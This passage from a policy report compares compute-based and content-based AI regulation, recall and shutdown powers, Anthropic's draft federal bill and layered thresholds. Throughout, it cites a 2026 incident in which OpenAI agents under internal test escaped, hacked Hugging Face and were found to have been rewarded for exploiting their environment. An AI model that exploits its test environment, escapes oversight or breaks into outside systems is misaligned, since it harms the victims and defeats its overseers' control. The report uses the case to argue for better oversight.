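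When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that come forward attract most of the scrutiny, which gives others a reason to stay silent. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but outsiders don't know whether other companies had any. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. A statute could offer firmer protection by reducing penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and completely.

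### Recalling a model or cutting off its compute

Whether a recall works depends on who has the weights. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it controlled the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter for every user at once.

An open-weight model is different because its developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% delete it when the developer asks, 1,000 working copies remain, and any of their owners can upload it again. A recall order can close the official download page and make large hosts remove their copies, which keeps the model from casual users but will not stop a determined attacker. This lack of outside control helped Hugging Face in July, when it could rely on GLM-5.2 because no outside company could filter its requests or switch the model off.

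Most of the preparation for open-weight models therefore has to happen before release, while the developer still has the only copy and a compute rule can require tests. After release, a regulator can warn likely targets, help them fix weaknesses, and have platforms remove harmful output.

Cutting off compute stops a model quickly if it runs in a known data centre, but it can also stop everything else there. Suppose runaway agents use 500 of a site's 10,000 chips, and the rest serve hospitals, schools and shops. If a regulator can only order the whole site to shut down, it stops 19 other chips for every one the agents use. Even then, code that the agents have left on other companies' machines may keep running.

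In July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs and delayed some of its training while keeping its products available. It could do this because it knew which jobs belonged to the evaluation. A government would need the same information to give an equally targeted order, so a shutdown power is much more useful if developers and cloud companies must keep a current record of which jobs run where. Hospitals and other essential services also need a backup that doesn't depend on the same provider.

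A block under a content rule can be just as blunt. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, people there could no longer use it for homework or translation, or for editing pictures. Malaysia lifted its block after about 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks, once the company had promised safeguards. Disabling picture editing would have been enough, but the governments could only block the whole service and wait for the company to act.

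### Who may block a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the Act, it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask a provider to reduce systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models, may talk to the provider before making a request. A provider that refuses a request can be fined. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a panel of scientists can also alert the office to a risk.

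The Commission can use Article 93 to enforce content rules as well as compute rules. The content rules include the copyright policy and the training-data summary, so in principle a developer could have to withdraw a model for breaching either, though a recall is unlikely to be a proportionate response to a late summary. The power to withdraw models is also little help against a model that was never on the market, such as OpenAI's research model.

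Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the US government a much narrower power. According to Stanciuc, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, met the same size thresholds as in SB 53, and came from one of the three sources in the table.

| | EU AI Act | Anthropic's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, subject to later court review | A federal judge, after the Commerce Department applies |
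| Size of harm | No fixed figure | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Type of harm | Any breach of the duties on general-purpose models, or a systemic risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Can another authority in the same territory act? | National authorities keep their powers under other laws | No other federal agency could suspend a model, and states could not do so over catastrophic risk |

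Under the draft, independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal court in Washington, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This process may be fast enough to delay a release, but it is far too slow to contain an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where agents did much of the damage within 13 hours. During an attack, only the developer, its cloud provider and the victim can act in time.

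The draft's thresholds depend on the size of the harm and ignore how likely it is, apart from requiring it to be foreseeable and imminent. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of causing $800 million in damage next month and another has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion. The expected damage is $400 million for the first and $100 million for the second, but only the second could cause enough damage to be blocked. The Grok images would not have met the thresholds. The Hugging Face break-in involved a cyberattack and an escape, but the government would have had to show that another escape was imminent and could be catastrophic.

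Critics object most strongly to the court procedure. Hashim reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission could tip a close case towards the developer, but it may matter less than it seems because the department would already have to prove a risk of catastrophe.

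Calvin also thinks the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. This is the most serious objection. A state judge can now order a company to stop a dangerous practice, as California is asking in its suit against OpenAI, and the draft would replace this with a single federal route that has a high threshold. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, criticises the draft for overriding state laws without creating a federal regime that can change over time. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for what counts as a safe model.

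A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an official who can block a model on vague grounds can also use that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim thinks Anthropic drafted the bill partly because it feared the executive branch, which had already targeted it. But a legislature can protect companies from abuse without making the government wait for a full court case. It could let the department suspend a release for two weeks if it gives written reasons, then require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. It could also lower the threshold of harm for a short delay while keeping it high for a permanent ban.

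A spokesperson for Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. He did not commit to changing the $1 billion threshold or the role of the court. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions on company security and escapes than the FRONTIER Act, the rival bill in Congress that he prefers overall.

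### Repairing the damage and restarting

A company can fix the immediate fault and still leave the cause in place. OpenAI removed the agents' stolen access and rebuilt the affected service in early July, but agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI's later investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The agents also kept trying when a task seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

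The fix therefore had to cover the training and the test as well as the security hole. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, stricter alignment requirements and much more computing power for monitoring its agents' reasoning. These measures are sensible, but no existing compute rule requires the company to prove that they work before it restarts similar tests. A rule could require an outside team to try to break the new safeguards first.

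The outside team should also choose how far back to look. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, wrote a 91-page analysis of the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, which matter most for preventing a repeat, and the day OpenAI finally noticed the agents.

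Under a content rule, the equivalent condition is that the filter must pass a test before the feature returns, with a pass mark that reflects how many people will use the feature. If users of Grok made another 3 million requests for sexualised pictures and a new filter stopped 99% of them, 30,000 would still get through. China's standard would pass a model that answered 90% of risky questions safely, and at that rate 300,000 of the 3 million requests would get through. For intimate images of real people, a regulator should set a much stricter mark and repeat the test after release, since users will look for wording that the first test missed.

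## Combining the two kinds of rule

A bill meant to deal with both sexual deepfakes and AI agents that escape human control needs content rules and compute rules, and it has to specify how they work together. A layered rule uses training compute as an inexpensive first filter and requires closer tests only for models above a set threshold. It also places content duties on everyone whose product can cause a particular harm, however little compute went into it.

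### A cheap filter, then a closer test

In the invented example of 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, inspecting every model above a high compute threshold found 7 of the 10 at a cost of 200 units. Testing every model found 9 for about 1,590 units. A layered rule could use the lower threshold, which 100 models exceed, 9 of them dangerous. Only those 100 would take the quick test, and the regulator would fully inspect the models the test flags, about 8 dangerous and 5 harmless. The tests and inspections would cost about 227 units, a seventh of the cost of testing everything.

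A layered rule can miss a dangerous model at either the compute threshold or the test. If only 2 of 10 dangerous models were above the threshold, the rule would find at most 2. It therefore needs a way to cover models below the threshold, such as the European Commission's power to designate them.

Heim and Koessler suggest five questions for a drafter: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what measurement identifies those models, at what value they become risky, and what to require of models above that value. It helps to ask these separately for each harm. Duties on sexual deepfakes need no measurement or threshold, while duties on cyberattacks can start from training compute. Drafters who set a single threshold for all of a bill's duties have probably not considered each harm separately.

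Heim and Koessler would also set higher thresholds for stricter duties. Environmental law offers a precedent for starting with a crude filter. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and does a more thorough study only if they do.

The closer test also needs rules about how much compute the agent gets. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an agent's measured ability changes when the limit on the compute it may use during a test is raised. A developer could therefore pass by stopping the test early. The statute could require results at several stated compute limits, including one as high as a well-funded attacker could afford.

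### What the closer look should examine

Both Heim and Koessler, and Frazier and Reddie, accept compute as a trigger for further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler would then test the model's capabilities, while Frazier and Reddie would examine its training data and intended use.

A model can pass a capability test and fail a data check, or the reverse. A medical model might show no dangerous abilities but be unreliable for patients missing from its data. A programming model might have excellent data for its intended use but also be very good at breaking into hospital networks. A bill can require both checks, since a data disclosure usually costs much less than a serious capability test.

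Heim and Koessler consider evasion difficult, but Frazier and Reddie worry that developers will switch to more efficient but less transparent methods, or move their training to countries with laxer rules. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, but there is no sign that it did so to evade regulation.

Frazier and Reddie would also rely less on statutes. They suggest ratings from an industry board, like the one that sets age ratings for video games, or failing that, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An industry board could start sooner, but a developer with something to hide could decline to take part.

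### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules that apply to large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks would count. They note that a legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with a compute threshold.

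Under an entity-based rule with a spending test, nobody has to settle how to count a model's compute to find out whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether operations count twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. And if a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, a small model built to that design might inherit its legal status. A regulator could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently.

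A covered company could report at regular intervals on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or runs. Between those reports, it would also report any decision likely to make its systems much more capable. Nobody would then have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

An entity-based rule can also cover dangers that don't come from a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a foreign government stealing a powerful algorithm, an employee sabotaging safety systems, and many small models working together. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, a security duty on OpenAI as a company would have applied whichever model it was testing.

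Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The layered rule has this problem, because a bad test result leads to expensive duties. The statute should therefore specify the tests, require them for every model above the compute threshold, and have outsiders run at least some of them.

Some spending is hard to classify, because some chips serve customers and produce training data at the same time, and some engineers work on both products and research. A company that spends about $1 billion could dispute how either is counted. It could also split its research among several subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to evade the rule this way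 would be fairly obvious.

The more serious gap is that the threshold misses a small firm with a dangerous model. A company that spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model for virus research falls far below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They would spend heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They think strict limits on who may possess capable models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

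Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of thresholds based on the developer, because these can miss small firms such as DeepSeek. They also worry that such thresholds would capture large companies that are only trying AI out, but this applies little to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI research.

The table lists the four types of threshold in the California report, the report's examples of each from other fields, and where each type might fit in a layered rule.

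| Type of threshold | Example from another field | Main weakness for AI | Place in a layered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | US workplaces with 10 or fewer employees are exempt from some injury records | Misses a small firm with a dangerous model | Company-wide duties, such as vetting staff |
| Cost, including compute | Factories need permits if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of regulated air pollutants a year, depending on the type | Predicts risk poorly and goes out of date | First filter |
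| Model | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Experts disagree about which tests to trust | Expensive safeguards |
| Impact | The EU places extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Nobody knows the figure before release, and it is hard to measure for open models | Duties added after release |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the type that matches the rule's purpose. They consider test results and observed impact promising once there are reliable ways to measure them.

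### Four designs and three developers

Three hypothetical developers show how the designs differ in practice. A startup with $2 million in revenue fine-tunes an open-weight image model to show people in different clothes. A mid-sized firm with $90 million in revenue and $150 million in AI research spending trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier company earns $20 billion and used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its best model.

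In the table, "safety duties" means a safety framework, capability tests, protection of the weights against theft, and incident reports. The size test, taken from Anthropic's framework, is $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Under the layered rule, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the regulator and put the model through a short capability test. The safety duties then apply to models that the test flags and to all comparable models of a large company, including unreleased ones.

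| Design | Image startup | Mid-sized firm | Frontier company | Main harms left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, above 10^26 FLOP | None | None | None | All |
| Compute only, above 10^25 FLOP | None | Safety duties | Safety duties | Sexual deepfakes, leaked personal data, copyright infringement |
| Content only | Image filter, labels, data summary | Labels, data summary, tests for dangerous answers | Same as the mid-sized firm | Stolen weights, escapes during internal tests |
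| Company size plus compute above 10^25 FLOP | None | None | Safety duties | Deepfakes, leaked data, copyright infringement, and any catastrophe involving the mid-sized firm's model |
| Layered | Image filter, labels, data summary | Content duties, notice and a short test. Safety duties if the test flags the model | Content duties and safety duties | Unnoticed dangerous models below 10^25 FLOP, altered copies of open-weight models |

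The first row is the most worrying because California's and New York's frontier laws would not cover this frontier company unless it had started a larger training run.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers both of the larger developers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described a threshold at about a tenth of the frontier's compute as very cautious. Our World in Data's highest current estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is about 94 times the 10^25 threshold. The caution seems justified now that some frontier models use less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

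Adding a size test spares the mid-sized firm the cost of the safety duties, but a dangerous ability might then appear in a model that nobody has to test. The firm's model used a quarter of the frontier company's compute. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year and the firm has access to the same methods, it could match the frontier company's current model in about nine months without using more compute.

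The layered rule would detect that ability at a fairly low cost to the firm. A short test would cost $100,000, about 0.1% of the firm's revenue. The firm would need full tests, costing $2 million or 2.2% of revenue, only if the short test flagged the model. A public body could pay for the full tests of firms below the size threshold, which would also give those firms less reason to run badly designed short tests.

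The startup has the same duties under the layered rule as under content rules alone, so the compute layer adds nothing to its compliance costs. If it publishes its fine-tuned weights, however, regulators can no longer rely on the filter.

### Duplicated duties and two regulators

Combining the rules can make a developer do the same work twice. A compute rule might require a frontier company to test whether its model can help make a biological weapon with the filters off, while a content rule requires it to test what users can get with the filters on. The two tests measure different things, but the same experts can write the tasks and run both tests in one secure setting. A bill that combines the rules should let the company submit a single evaluation that reports both results.

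Conflicting definitions are harder to notice. California and the EU, for example, differ in how they treat companies that fine-tune a model. If a combined bill uses "developer" for the company that trains a model, the one that modifies it and the one that offers it to the public, the image startup may have to describe training data it has never seen. A separate term for each would avoid this, because the startup would then have to describe only the images it added.

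Two regulators can also give incompatible orders. A privacy office might tell a company to delete users' conversations after 30 days, while a security office tells it to keep records for a year in case of an attack. The bill should state which order takes priority, or let the company keep a copy that only incident investigators can open.

An incident report can also reach the wrong office and stay there. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing these reports with the agencies with authority and expertise in the relevant field. A single office could receive all reports and forward those about deepfakes to the consumer regulator and those about escaped agents to the security regulator.

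In the United States, different levels of government may end up setting the two layers of rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would set national standards for audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim reports that the bill and Anthropic's draft would both override state frontier laws such as SB 53 but leave child safety and some other state laws in place. The frontier company would benefit, but the image startup, which has only content duties and far less money for lawyers, could still face different rules in each state.

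### Checks for an existing bill

Somebody reviewing a bill can start with these questions.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does each duty address? | The bill names the harm beside the duty | One threshold controls every duty |
| Who decides whether the rule covers a company? | The company files its figures and the regulator can inspect its records | A company that considers itself exempt tells nobody |
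| What happens to a dangerous model below the threshold? | The regulator can designate it, and the company can appeal | Only a new law can cover it |
| Who may revise the threshold? | A regulator, within limits set by the legislature | Only the legislature |
| When must the review take place? | On fixed dates and after certain events | "Periodically" |
| What would show that the rule has failed? | The bill lists measurable signs | The bill has no test of success |

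New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but letting employers decide for themselves whether the law applies has made compliance hard to check. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell. Bommasani and colleagues treat the case as a warning for AI thresholds. Outsiders would have similar trouble checking a compute threshold. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

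Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. No legislature can work at that pace. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A legislature could instead let a regulator raise or lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten, with written reasons and subject to a legislative veto.

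Even companies that support these laws change their minds about the right compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it backed SB 53 in 2025, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

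The bill should also tell the regulator which changes matter. Heim and Koessler think the EU AI Act's reference to more efficient hardware may rest on a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips let more firms reach the threshold but don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any more dangerous. They also criticise the Act for leaving out new knowledge about which models pose risks and changes in how well society can cope with those risks.

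A threshold is too high if a model below it does as well on the capability tests as the models above it. The regulator can check this by testing a few of the most capable exempt models each year.

A compute threshold may be too low if it covers more models than the regulator can inspect. If a full inspection takes ten staff-weeks, 20 examiners who each work 46 weeks a year can complete 92 a year. That is too few for the 103 to 306 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If a short test flags about 13% of those models, as in the layered example, the office would need to fully inspect only 13 to 40.

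The short test can also stop working as developers learn to game it. The regulator can check for this each year by fully inspecting ten randomly chosen models that passed. If the test in the layered example caught only half of the dangerous models above the threshold, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous model that the test missed. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence in the first year that the test still works, but stronger evidence if it continued for several years.

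Content duties need similar measurements. For a removal duty, the regulator can count how many images reappear after removal and how many removals were wrong. It can test a filter with newly written requests each month, since developers may have trained the filter on the old ones.

After a serious incident, the regulator should check every definition that determined whether the law applied. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was also too narrow, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably not have made the break-in reportable in California unless the state had broadened that definition too.
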